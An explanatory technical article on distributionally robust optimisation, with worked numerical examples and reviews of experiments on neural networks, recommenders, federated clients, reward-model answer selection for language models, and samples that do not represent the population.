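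Such tuning favours the method with a parameter to tune, because of the optimizer's curse. Even if ten radii all performed exactly as well as the sample average, the one with the best score could appear better by about 1.5 standard errors.

Tuning on the training sample avoids this bias but can be very inaccurate. In the stock-ordering problem with 15 observations, the best δ was −0.0016, but the bootstrap estimates averaged +0.014.

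## Does the advantage carry over to neural networks trained on users' data?

The advantage can carry over to neural networks, but a network may fit its training data so closely that DRO has almost nothing left to reweight. When DRO helped, researchers had usually kept the network from fitting every training example, and rare groups gained the most. One study of recommender systems also found better average performance. Most of these experiments did not test the network on people outside the training data, so they give only indirect evidence about unseen users.

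### When every training loss is close to zero

A service that features three bands can't please every one of a thousand listeners, so the adversary can always exploit differences between them. But a network with millions of parameters can give the right answer for every training example. If every loss is zero, every weighted average of the losses is also zero, so the network is optimal for both methods.

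When the training losses are small, the adversary can't raise the average loss much by reweighting the examples. With a thousand examples and ρ = 10, no example can get more than about 5.5 times an equal share of the weight, so the worst-case loss is at most about 5.5 times the average. If the average training loss is 0.001, the worst case is at most about 0.0055. The same network might have an average loss of 0.2 on held-out examples, and the training losses are almost no help in predicting where those errors will be.

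Sagawa and colleagues encountered this problem in 2019 with group DRO, which minimises the average loss of the worst-off group. Besides the celebrity photographs (CelebA), they used Waterbirds, where the network must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and MultiNLI, where it must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each data set has a misleading pattern that fails in a few small groups. For example, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show one on land.

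With standard training, every network classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly, even in its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues then tried to prevent such a close fit, either by penalising the size of the parameters much more strongly or by stopping training early. The table gives held-out accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

| Data | Standard: sample average | Standard: DRO | Strong penalty: sample average | Strong penalty: DRO | Early stopping: sample average | Early stopping: DRO |
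|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 21.3 | 84.6 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 37.8 | 86.7 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | – | – | 66.0 | 77.7 |

"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" reports that DRO brought no improvement under standard training. Its results show no gain on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 percentage points, although both networks fitted every training photograph. This is possible because two methods can fit the same training data perfectly and still produce different networks.

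The regularised columns exaggerate DRO's advantage, because regularisation made the sample-average networks much worse on the smallest bird and celebrity groups. When each method uses its best setting for the worst group, DRO's lead on that group is still large, at 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. But at those settings, DRO's average accuracy is 1 to 4 points lower than that of sample-average optimisation on all three data sets. The test examples were new photographs and sentence pairs, and the experiment did not treat people as the unit.

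Even a regularised network can generalise much worse for a small group than for a large one. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant the designer tunes. This adds $0.134C$ for a group of 56 and $0.017C$ for a group of 3,500, so training gives more weight to the groups whose losses are least reliable.

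### Why the weights can stop mattering

*On the Relation between Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Curation* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) connects DRO with minimising the same loss on a suitably weighted training set. For convex losses, if we fix the adversary's weights at their final values, the robust solution also minimises the weighted average loss. DRO is then a way of choosing weights, and it can achieve only what some fixed weighting of the data could achieve.

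If a model can fit every training example, how the examples are weighted may make no difference. Suppose a linear model has more parameters than examples, starts with all its parameters at zero, and is trained by small gradient steps on the squared error. Each step adds multiples of the examples' feature vectors to the parameters, so the parameters are always a combination of those vectors. If no feature vector is a combination of the others, exactly one such set of parameters fits every example. Training ends there whatever fixed positive weights the designer chooses, although the weights affect which examples the model fits first.

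Zhai, Dan, Kolter and Ravikumar proved in 2022 that something similar happens in very wide neural networks, including when the weights on training examples change during training, as they do in DRO. They also found that a little regularisation doesn't help if the network can still fit nearly all its training data. Sagawa and colleagues' experiments agree with this, since they had to multiply the usual penalty by 1,000 for CelebA and by 10,000 for Waterbirds.

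Cobo Aguilera, Artés-Rodríguez and colleagues (2020) tested the variance-based form of DRO directly in image networks in *Robust Sampling in Deep Learning*. They started from Duchi and Namkoong's objective. Computing exact worst-case weights would have been too slow, so they replaced part of each small training batch with the examples that had the highest losses in the previous batch. In another version, they did this once per pass through the data.

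The improvements from DRO were statistically significant only without dropout, a standard regulariser that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Cobo Aguilera and colleagues judged DRO and dropout about equally helpful. A designer who already uses dropout may therefore gain little from adding this kind of DRO.

They also varied the training set from 1,000 to 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Their methods usually beat the baseline, but the baseline was the most accurate with all 60,000 images. We would expect this if DRO helps most in small samples. But they compared one baseline with several versions and settings of their own method, and no setting won consistently, so some of the apparent wins could be luck. The units were again images rather than users.

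### Counting errors by example or by user

In 2018 Hu and colleagues proved a more basic limit on what DRO can do for classifiers. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a classifier gets a share e of the sample wrong, its variance is e(1 − e), and under the chi-squared ball its worst-case error rate is

$$e+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho\,e(1-e)}{n}}$$

until this reaches 1, where it stays. The expression rises with e, so the classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest worst-case error. With a thousand examples and ρ = 10, error rates of 10% and 12% become 14.2% and 16.6%. The numbers change, but the ranking doesn't. The music service faced the same situation when every fan of a set of bands played it equally often.

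In practice, designers train networks on smoother losses, such as the logistic loss, and DRO can then change the classifier, which is how it changed the number of errors in the HIV-1 experiment. Hu and colleagues' result still removes one reason to expect an improvement, because if only errors matter, minimising the robust objective gives the same classifier as minimising the average.

The result also depends on reweighting individual answers. Suppose a thousand users each ask the same number of questions. Model A gets 10% of every user's questions wrong. Model B gets none wrong for 80% of users and 45% wrong for the rest, so its average error is 9%. If the adversary reweights individual answers, DRO and average-case optimisation both select B. If it reweights users instead, each user's loss is an error rate between 0 and 1, and B's rates have a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.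 At ρ = 10, B's worst-case error is 11.5% and A's is 10%, so DRO selects A.

A designer who cares about unseen users should therefore average each user's losses before applying DRO. Otherwise DRO can weight a user's 500 records separately, as if they came from 500 unrelated people, and the calculation will greatly overstate the number of users in the sample.

### Wrong labels and other outliers

DRO gives more weight to hard examples, which can include examples with wrong labels. The danger is greatest with conditional value at risk (CVaR), a form of DRO that minimises the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. If 2% of the labels are wrong and those examples have the highest losses, they receive 2% of the weight in an ordinary average but 20% in CVaR with α = 0.1.

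In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied this with COMPAS, a collection of criminal records used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They trained a small network on 5,049 records, minimising either the average loss on the sample, CVaR or the chi-squared DRO loss. On the test records, both robust methods were less accurate than average-loss training, overall and for the worst-served of four demographic groups. Their accuracy also jumped up and down from one pass through the data to the next, although their losses fell steadily.

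To find out whether outliers were responsible, Zhai and colleagues trained an ordinary network, deleted the 200 training records with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had deleted 1,000. On the remaining 4,049 records, DRO became accurate and stable. They then flipped 20% of the labels at random. The sample-average network got only slightly worse, while both robust networks again became much less accurate and less stable.

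The deletion test is suggestive, but a high loss doesn't prove that a record is wrong. The test removed a fifth of the training data, probably including some unusual defendants whose records were correct. Flipping labels gives clearer evidence, because the researchers knew exactly what they had changed.

Zhai and colleagues propose a remedy called DORO, for distributional and outlier robust optimisation. In each training batch it

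1. computes every example's loss and sorts the losses;
2. sets aside the share ε with the highest losses, as possible outliers;
3. computes the robust loss on the others and updates the network.

With a batch of 100, ε = 5% and α = 20%, DORO ignores the five highest losses and minimises the average of the next nineteen. This made DRO more accurate and more stable on the original COMPAS data, and Zhai and colleagues also report improvements on celebrity photographs and online comments. The designer has to guess ε, and can't tell from the losses alone whether a label is wrong or the model is serving a correctly recorded person badly. A designer who uses DORO to help people with rare tastes may therefore exclude some of them.

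These experiments used much larger balls than the last.fm experiment. Zhai and colleagues set the radius to ½(1/α − 1)², where α is the population share of the smallest group they wanted to protect. For a group of 10%, the radius is 40.5, whereas ρ = 10 with a thousand listeners gives 0.01. A radius four thousand times as large lets the adversary concentrate on a few unusual examples. The poor COMPAS results are therefore a warning about protecting small, unknown groups, but much weaker evidence about a small correction for sampling error. Each COMPAS record describes a defendant, so the experiment did at least test on new people.

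In *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, Zhou and Liu (2026) prove guarantees for such large, fixed balls, and these cover networks with one hidden layer. For the chi-squared ball, the gap between the trained network's worst-case loss and the best achievable worst-case loss shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$. At that rate, halving the guaranteed gap takes 16 times as many examples. The guarantee also weakens as the network gets wider.

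Their guarantee for the average loss is looser still. If losses lie between 0 and M, and the best achievable average loss is R, then with unlimited data the bound for a chi-squared ball of fixed radius r is

$$\sqrt{(1+2r)\,M\,R}.$$

With M = 1, R = 0.04 and r = 0.5, the bound is 0.28, seven times the best average. The network may do far better than the bound, but the theorem is no reason to expect DRO to improve the average. In simulations with linear classifiers, Zhou and Liu found that penalising large parameters improved generalisation under the worst-case objective, which is consistent with the earlier results for networks.

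### A recommender that users had already trained

Acharya and colleagues studied a setting closer to the music service. They tested DRO on SASRec, a network that predicts which item a user will view next from the items they viewed before. Their main dataset, from the online shop Retailrocket, had 22,178 users, 17,803 items and about 16 views per user. They averaged the loss over each user's sequence, so the robust methods reweighted users or groups of users.

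The comparison covered three kinds of DRO. Group DRO shifts weight towards the groups with the highest loss in the current training batch. Streaming DRO does the same with a running estimate of each group's loss, which makes it less sensitive to a single unusual batch. CVaR needs no groups and trains on the users with the highest losses in each batch.

In the test, the network predicted the last item each user viewed. A prediction scored 1 if it ranked that item first, 0.63 if second, progressively less down to twentieth place, and 0 below that. The table shows the average scores for users who mostly viewed unpopular items (niche), mostly popular ones (popular) or a mixture (diverse), in the version where each type of user supplied a third of the training data.

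| Method | Niche | Diverse | Popular | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample average | 0.214 | 0.210 | 0.240 | 0.225 |
| Group DRO | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.248 | 0.230 |
| Streaming DRO | 0.214 | 0.215 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| CVaR | 0.225 | 0.228 | 0.256 | 0.239 |

CVaR raised the overall average by 6% and helped all three types of user. Niche users gained slightly less than the others, though one might expect a robust method to help them most. CVaR still beat the sample average when Acharya and colleagues changed the group sizes and when they grouped users by the length of their history. They report similar results for 6,040 users of a film-rating site.

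DRO can affect training more here than in the bird photographs, because the network probably kept substantial losses that differed between users. Nobody can reliably predict which of 17,803 items a shopper will view next, and Acharya and colleagues used a fixed number of training passes. They did not report the training losses, so this explanation is an inference.

Tuning may also explain part of the robust methods' advantage. Acharya and colleagues chose a setting for each robust method that gave the best overall validation score, while sample-average training had no such setting. They fixed the number of training passes and the network's design for all methods, which keeps the comparison simple but may suit some methods better than others. CVaR's lead looks too consistent for tuning alone to explain, but comparing it with other adjustable regularisers would help show how much of the lead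 comes from robustness.

Group DRO's results depended heavily on how users were grouped. Grouping them by history length raised the score of users with long histories from 0.229 to 0.277 and the overall average from 0.225 to 0.237. With popularity groups, the overall average reached only 0.230. In one split, the long-history group contained 20 users. Their average score was 0.013 with sample-average training, 0.000 with group DRO and 0.083 with CVaR, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

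The experiment measured how well the network predicts new behaviour by users already in its training data. Only each user's last two items were held out, one for tuning and one for the test. SASRec works from a sequence of items and doesn't need separate parameters for each user, so the researchers could have held out a fifth of the users completely and tested the same network on them. They could also have trained it on 500, 2,000 and 10,000 users to see whether DRO's advantage grew as the sample shrank.

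### Clients who took no part in training

Researchers in federated learning draw this distinction more carefully. There, each user's phone or computer, called a client, keeps its own data and sends only updates to a shared model. In 2021, Yuan, Morningstar, Ning and Singhal proposed measuring two drops in performance separately. The out-of-sample gap is the drop from a client's training data to new data from the same client. The participation gap is the further drop from participating clients to clients that took no part in training. By their definitions, the Retailrocket test covers only the out-of-sample gap, while the last.fm experiment concerns listeners who took no part in training.

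Pillutla, Laguel, Malick and Harchaoui tested a form of DRO on clients outside the training set. Their method, superquantile aggregation, minimises the average loss of the worst-served share of clients. ("Superquantile" is another name for CVaR.) Its average error was competitive with that of ordinary federated training, and its errors for the worst-served clients were lower.

As in the influence experiment, improving the worst cases doesn't guarantee a better average. If robust training lowered one unseen client's error rate from 40% to 25% but raised nine others' from 10% to 12%, the average error rate would rise from 13.0% to 13.3%.

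### Language models and a handful of annotators

Companies tune language models on the judgements of human annotators, who are a small sample of the people who will use the model. Usually a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the annotators' scores. A common method called best-of-K then generates K answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest predicted score. This method is prone to the optimizer's curse, because an answer can score highest due to an error in the reward model.

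Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, replace the average score in this last step with a robust one and leave the language model itself unchanged. If an answer has scores $R_1,\dots,R_n$, its robust value is

$$V=-\frac1\beta\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\beta R_i}\right).$$

As in the version of DRO that Gotoh and colleagues studied, the adversary incurs a penalty for unequal weights, here measured by relative entropy. For small β, the robust value is again roughly the mean minus β/2 times the variance. Suppose five people rate one answer 9, 9, 9, 9 and 4, and another 8, 8, 8, 7 and 7. With β = 1, the robust values are 5.6 and 7.5, so DARC picks the second answer, even though the first has the higher mean (8.0 against 7.6). A variant, DARC-ε, takes all answers whose robust value is within 0.25 of the best and picks the one with the least disagreement.

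Such a rule could use a few annotators' ratings to choose answers for everyone else. Zou and colleagues derive a guarantee for that case, but it is far too weak to be useful with so few people. With four raters per answer, 16 candidate answers and a 5% chance of failure, their lemma gives a lower bound equal to the average rating minus 1.8 standard deviations and a further 50 points, on a scale from 0 to 10. The 50 points are the same for every answer, so they don't affect which one is chosen, but they always put the bound below the bottom of the scale.

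In Zou and colleagues' main human test, five annotators rated each answer to 500 prompts without knowing which method had selected it. They describe a protocol in which some annotators' ratings guide the selection and others' ratings evaluate it. However, the main figures for DARC-ε are identical to those in a later comparison where a reward model guided the selection. In that procedure, another language model rewords each answer several times, and the spread of the reward model's scores replaces human disagreement. The answers were therefore rated by people whose ratings hadn't guided the selection, but the method apparently didn't learn from a small sample of raters.

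DARC-ε raised the average human rating from 7.56 to 8.08 and lowered the typical spread between raters from 0.67 to 0.55. It helped most on the prompts where raters had disagreed most about the ordinary choice. A separate analysis of absolute ratings in the same paper also shows an average improvement over the baseline, but of only 0.13, a quarter as much, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The gain in the mean also depended on the language model. When Zou and colleagues started from a model that had already had noise-resistant preference training, DARC-ε barely changed the average rating (8.15 instead of 8.17) but lowered the spread from 0.69 to 0.58. By the reward model's own scores, DARC-ε's mean was 1.5% to 3.3% lower than that of ordinary best-of-K in five comparisons, much as robustness slightly lowered the mean in the portfolio problem.

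Human ratings may have risen while predicted scores fell because DARC avoided answers that the reward model had overrated. A predicted score that changes a lot when only the wording changes is a sign of error in the reward model, even if people agree about the answer. For one simple riddle about a race, predicted scores had a standard deviation of 3.2 across rewordings, while the human raters agreed completely. Across prompts, the spread in predicted scores and the spread in human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65, which fell to 0.41 after adjusting for average score and length. DARC's success may therefore owe as much to avoiding the reward model's errors as to respecting differences between people.

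Zou and colleagues varied the number of candidate answers, the strength of the penalty and the number of rewordings, but not the number of annotators. To test whether robustness helps with a small sample of people, they would need to choose answers using the ratings of two, four or eight annotators, evaluate every choice with a separate large group, and repeat the process with new annotators. The repetitions would let them estimate the between-sample variance, which the reported spread between raters does not measure.

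### An adversary that changes the labels

Much of the work on robust preference training guards against unreliable labels. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses training data in which annotators rank several answers to the same prompt. An annotator might have been careless or found two answers almost equally good, so the method lets an adversary move a share r of the probability from the observed ranking to any other. The adversary cannot change which prompts or answers appear in the data.

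With ten answers there are 3.6 million possible rankings, but Wu and colleagues prove that the worst one is simply the model's own ranking in reverse. The robust loss is

$$(1-r)\,\ell(\text{observed ranking})+r\,\ell(\text{model's ranking reversed}),$$

so computing it takes little more than sorting ten scores.

This adversary still affects training after the model has fitted every training label. For a pair of answers, let g be the model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other. The ordinary loss is $\log(1+e^{-g})$, which training can push towards zero by making g ever larger. When g is positive, the robust loss is $\log(1+e^{-g})+rg$, which rises again once g is large enough. With r = 0.1, the robust loss is lowest when g is about 2.2, where the model gives the preferred answer a 90% chance of being better. Longer training does not push that probability above 90%.

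That protects a model from trusting a doubtful ranking too much, but it doesn't account for users whose tastes differ from the annotators'. If every annotator prefers long answers and half of all users prefer short ones, the model can learn the wrong preference for those users even when the rankings are perfectly reliable. Wu and colleagues report that their method roughly maintained performance with clean labels and improved it with noisy ones. In the tests where the model generated its own candidate answers, a reward model and GPT-4 judged the results, so those tests did not measure new users' satisfaction.

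## What changes when the observed users are not a random sample?

If the observed listeners volunteered, more data from the same source makes the sample average more precise but doesn't remove its bias. Suppose volunteers would play a given set of bands 150 times each on average, the whole population would play it 100 times, and the standard deviation is 500. With 1,000 volunteers and ρ = 10, subtracting the DRO penalty gives a lower bound of about 79 plays, which is below the true average. The bound rises to about 128 with 10,000 volunteers and about 143 with 100,000, both above the true average, because the penalty shrinks as the sample grows.

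Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, gives an exact expression for the error of a sample average, however the sample came about:

$$\bar z_{\text{sample}}-\bar z_{\text{population}}=c\,\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\;\sigma.$$

Here N is the population size, n the sample size, σ the population standard deviation, and c the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and the value z. Random sampling keeps c close to zero, at about $1/\sqrt N$, but volunteering may not. If 36,000 of 360,000 listeners volunteer and c is 0.05, the sample average is off by 75 plays, about as much as the typical error from a random sample of 44 people.

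Much smaller correlations also make estimates less accurate when the population is large. Meng used a survey about the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 for reported Trump votes. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million self-selected voters are about as accurate as those of 400 voters chosen at random.

Simulations in *Welfare at Risk* (2025) show the same failure for a lower bound on a policy's welfare. The target population differed from the training population by a chi-squared divergence of 0.080. Without robustness, the bound was −0.091 even with no estimation error, which is above the true value of −0.206. With samples of 40, 150 or 600, it almost never held. The bound became reliable with a robustness radius about as large as the shift, plus a margin for sampling error.

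### What a reweighting can correct

Suppose older listeners make up 5% of the volunteers and 20% of the population. The right weights then count each older volunteer four times and everyone else 0.84 times. The chi-squared divergence between the two mixtures is

$$\tfrac12\left[0.05\left(\frac{0.20}{0.05}-1\right)^2+0.95\left(\frac{0.80}{0.95}-1\right)^2\right]\approx 0.237.$$

With 1,000 volunteers, the ball contains the true mixture only if ρ is at least 237. At ρ = 10, the adversary can raise the share of older listeners to 8.1% with 1,000 volunteers, but only to 5.3% with 100,000. The designer has to raise ρ in proportion to n to keep the true mixture inside the ball.

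A ball that large also contains many mixtures unrelated to age. The adversary can shift weight from enthusiastic listeners to indifferent ones of any age, which lowers the average by up to 0.69 standard deviations, or 344 plays. If older listeners play the chosen bands 100 fewer times than others, the true correction is only 15 plays.

The required radius rises steeply as a type becomes rarer in the sample. If older listeners were 0.2% of the volunteers, the radius would need to be 9.8 instead of 0.237. If none volunteered, no radius would be enough, because the adversary would have no older listeners to reweight. DRO can still happen to help an unseen type if its members resemble some badly served volunteers.

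### A radius that does not shrink

In their work on "uniform performance", Duchi and Namkoong use a fixed radius r instead of the shrinking radius ρ/n. They want a model that does fairly well on every population within that distance of the one that supplied the data. The robust model minimises the highest average loss across those populations. But Duchi and Namkoong point out that for shifts other than the worst one, it need not beat the model that minimises average loss on the sample.

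For the chi-squared ball, they show that the worst-case loss equals

$$\min_{\eta}\left\{\sqrt{1+2r}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)^2\big]}+\eta\right\}.$$

Only losses above the threshold η affect the objective, and larger losses affect it more. If five users have losses of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and r = 0.4, the best threshold is about 1.63 and the worst-case loss is 6.48, compared with an average of 4. The user with no loss is below the threshold, so the designer could let that user's loss rise to 1.6 without increasing the worst-case loss.

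The threshold stays where it is if the ball's size is fixed, but if the ball shrinks, the threshold eventually falls below nearly every user's loss, and the objective becomes the average loss plus a variance penalty.

CVaR is the average loss of the worst-off fraction α of people. It equals the worst-case average loss over a similar ball, in which no person's weight may rise by more than a factor of 1/α. The older listeners' weight has to rise fourfold, so the ball for α = 25% includes that shift. A designer may find it easier to choose "the worst-off quarter" than a radius of 0.237.

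### Slower learning

Robustness to large shifts can require much more data. Duchi and Namkoong study a family of balls with an exponent k, where the chi-squared ball has k = 2 and smaller exponents make it cheaper for the adversary to put very large weights on a few people. Apart from logarithmic factors, the gap between the learned model's worst-case loss and the best achievable one shrinks as

$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

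| Exponent k | Rate | Data needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as much |
| 1.25 | $n^{-1/5}$ | 32 times as much |

The paper also proves that no method can improve on these rates for every population, so the slower rates come from the worst-case objective rather than the algorithm. With a chi-squared ball, the rate is still the usual $n^{-1/2}$, but the constants grow with the ball's radius.

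The slower rates arise because rare users can determine the answer. Suppose one user in a thousand suffers a large loss and everyone else suffers none. With r = 0.5, the adversary can give such users 3.3% of the weight when k = 2 and 6.0% when k = 1.5. But a random sample of a thousand users has a 37% chance of including none of them, so the designer often can't tell that they exist. The slower rates are for the worst case. For a fixed population with suitably smooth losses, Duchi and Namkoong show that the error in the model's parameters shrinks at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

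### Typed digits among handwritten ones

In one experiment, Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers on 60,000 images of digits, nearly all handwritten, and tested them on typed digits. They varied the share of typed images in the training data from zero to 10% and gave the classifiers no information about which images were typed. The table gives the percentage of typed test digits that each method got wrong, with r = 50 for DRO.

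| Typed images in training | Sample average | DRO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.35 | 16.78 |
| 0.1% (60 images) | 12.14 | 10.40 |
| 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 0.61 |

The gains were larger on some difficult digits. With 100 typed images in training, DRO cut the error on typed nines from 19.0% to 10.8%. With no typed images to reweight, DRO lowered the error on nines but raised it on sixes from 35.6% to 38.4%.

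Adding 60 typed images to the training data helped about nine times as much as using DRO without them. A service with no older volunteers would probably gain more from recruiting a few than from enlarging DRO's uncertainty ball.

DRO lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. With a 0.2-point loss and the gain measured with 60 typed images, DRO makes fewer errors overall only if typed digits make up more than about 10% of the target population, so it makes more errors if they remain at 0.1%.

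### Moving the data points

With a Wasserstein ball, the adversary can change the observed users as well as their weights. The ball's radius limits the average distance the users are moved. If each listener has a taste score from 0 to 1, moving a fifth of them from 0.3 to 0.9 is an average change of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A ball of radius 0.12 around a sample of listeners who all score 0.3 therefore includes a population in which a fifth score 0.9, even though no listener with that score volunteered.

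This distance also depends on how different the types are. Raising a type's share from 5% to 20% gives a distance of 0.09 if the two types score 0.3 and 0.9, but 0.0075 if they score 0.3 and 0.35. The chi-squared divergence is 0.237 in both cases.

The designer needs a model of how much a listener at 0.9 would value each set of bands, but the volunteers provide no direct evidence of this. If there were no taste scores, the adversary could alter the play counts instead. Suppose the distance between two listeners is the largest difference in their play counts for any one band. An adversary with a budget of ε can then lower every set's average by exactly ε plays, provided the average is at least ε. Because this penalty is the same for every set, DRO picks the same bands as average-case optimisation.

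Duchi and Namkoong also note that Wasserstein problems have tractable forms only in restrictive cases, whereas the chi-squared ball is easier to compute with.

### Setting the radius with fifty people from the target population

Nobody can read the size of an unknown shift from the volunteers alone. A small sample from the target population can help, as Mo, Qi and Liu (2020), in *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules*, show for rules that assign one of two treatments according to a patient's characteristics. Their procedure has three steps:

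1. Fit a robust rule to the training data for each of many radii.
2. Use a small calibration sample from the target population to estimate how well each rule would do there.
3. Keep the rule with the highest estimate.

The calibration sample can include treatments and outcomes, or only patients' characteristics. If it includes only characteristics, the designer has to predict the outcomes with a model fitted to the training data. These predictions are less noisy than 50 real outcomes, but they are misleading if the treatment works differently in the target population.

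Mo and colleagues trained simple linear rules on 1,000 simulated patients and calibrated the radius with 50. The table shows how much each rule improved on assigning treatments at random. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Target population | Standard rule | DRO, calibrated with outcomes | DRO, calibrated with characteristics | Best linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 0.944 | 0.837 | 0.921 | 0.994 |
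| Characteristics far from training | 1.567 | 8.371 | 8.459 | 9.270 |
| One subgroup falls from 75% to 10% | 1.143 | 1.267 | 1.160 | 1.665 |

When the characteristics shifted a lot, DRO reached about 90% of the best possible score, while the standard rule reached 17%. But an ordinary penalised regression scored 6.32 without any calibration sample, so DRO was not needed for much of the gain. In the subgroup case, which is closest to the example of older listeners, the better robust rule closed only about a quarter of the gap between the standard rule and the best one. With no shift, calibration noise sometimes made the radius larger than necessary, which lowered the score by 2% or 11%.

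The shift matters here partly because the rules are too simple to give every kind of patient the treatment that suits them. Mo and colleagues show that if a rule could do this, and the treatments' effects on each kind of patient stayed the same, the best rule would not change with the mixture of patients. A music service that features one set of bands for everyone is at the other extreme, because it can't adapt to individual listeners.

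They also tested the method on data from an HIV trial with few women. They trained on 651 patients, 108 of them women, calibrated with 50 other women and tested on the remaining 22. Over 1,500 random splits, the standard rule raised women's counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, by an average of 10.6 per cubic millimetre. DRO raised them by 11.8 when calibrated with the women's outcomes and by 11.2 when calibrated with their characteristics. The standard errors were about 0.85, and every split reused the same 180 women, so this is weak evidence of a gain.

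The best radius in hindsight gave 13.9, but calibration on a sample of 50 women didn't select that radius. Mo and colleagues suggest that extreme outcomes made the estimates from this sample too noisy. The standard rule in the main comparison also didn't use the data from these 50 women, which a designer could have added to its training data.

The music service would have a similar problem. In the earlier cross-validation example, a thousand listeners gave a standard error of about 6 plays, and 50 would give 28. A sample of 50 would be enough to detect a serious mismatch but too small to choose between similar radii.

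### When the population's make-up is known

If the service knows that older listeners are 20% of the population, it can use survey reweighting, which sets each type's weight to its population share divided by its sample share. The weights are again 4 and 0.84, but now the designer applies them directly instead of preparing for every mixture that is equally far from the sample. Suppose everyone of the same type gives a set of bands the same number of plays:

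| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Plays per older listener | 200 | 70 |
| Plays per other listener | 100 | 110 |
| Sample average (5% older) | 105 | 108 |
| Worst case, r = 0.237 | 100 | 102 |
| Population average (20% older) | 120 | 102 |

Both the sample average and DRO favour set B, although set A is much better for the population. The ball contains the true mixture, but for set A the adversary gives older listeners no weight, when the service needs to give them more. DRO accounts for the size of the shift but not its direction, which is useful when the direction is unknown. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) derives error bounds that favour DRO over robust satisficing when a designer knows only the size of the shift.

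Unequal weights make the average noisier. In this example, a thousand volunteers provide about as much precision as 679 equally weighted ones, and all the service's data on older listeners comes from 50 people. The designer could still use a small ball of distributions around the reweighted sample to account for this sampling error.

Reweighting also assumes that older volunteers resemble other older listeners. If only the keenest older listeners volunteer, counting each one four times makes the problem worse. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two weighted surveys of vaccine uptake in India with official records. The survey with a median of 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for the one with a median of 2,700.

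*Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) uses DRO for this remaining bias. It lets recorded traits such as age affect a person's chance of entering the sample by any amount, but limits the effect of everything else to a constant factor Γ. The adversary can then vary outcomes among people with the same recorded traits only within that limit. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) applies the same limit to choosing a policy for an unknown target population. The designer still has to judge how large Γ should be, since the sample contains no information about the people who stayed away.
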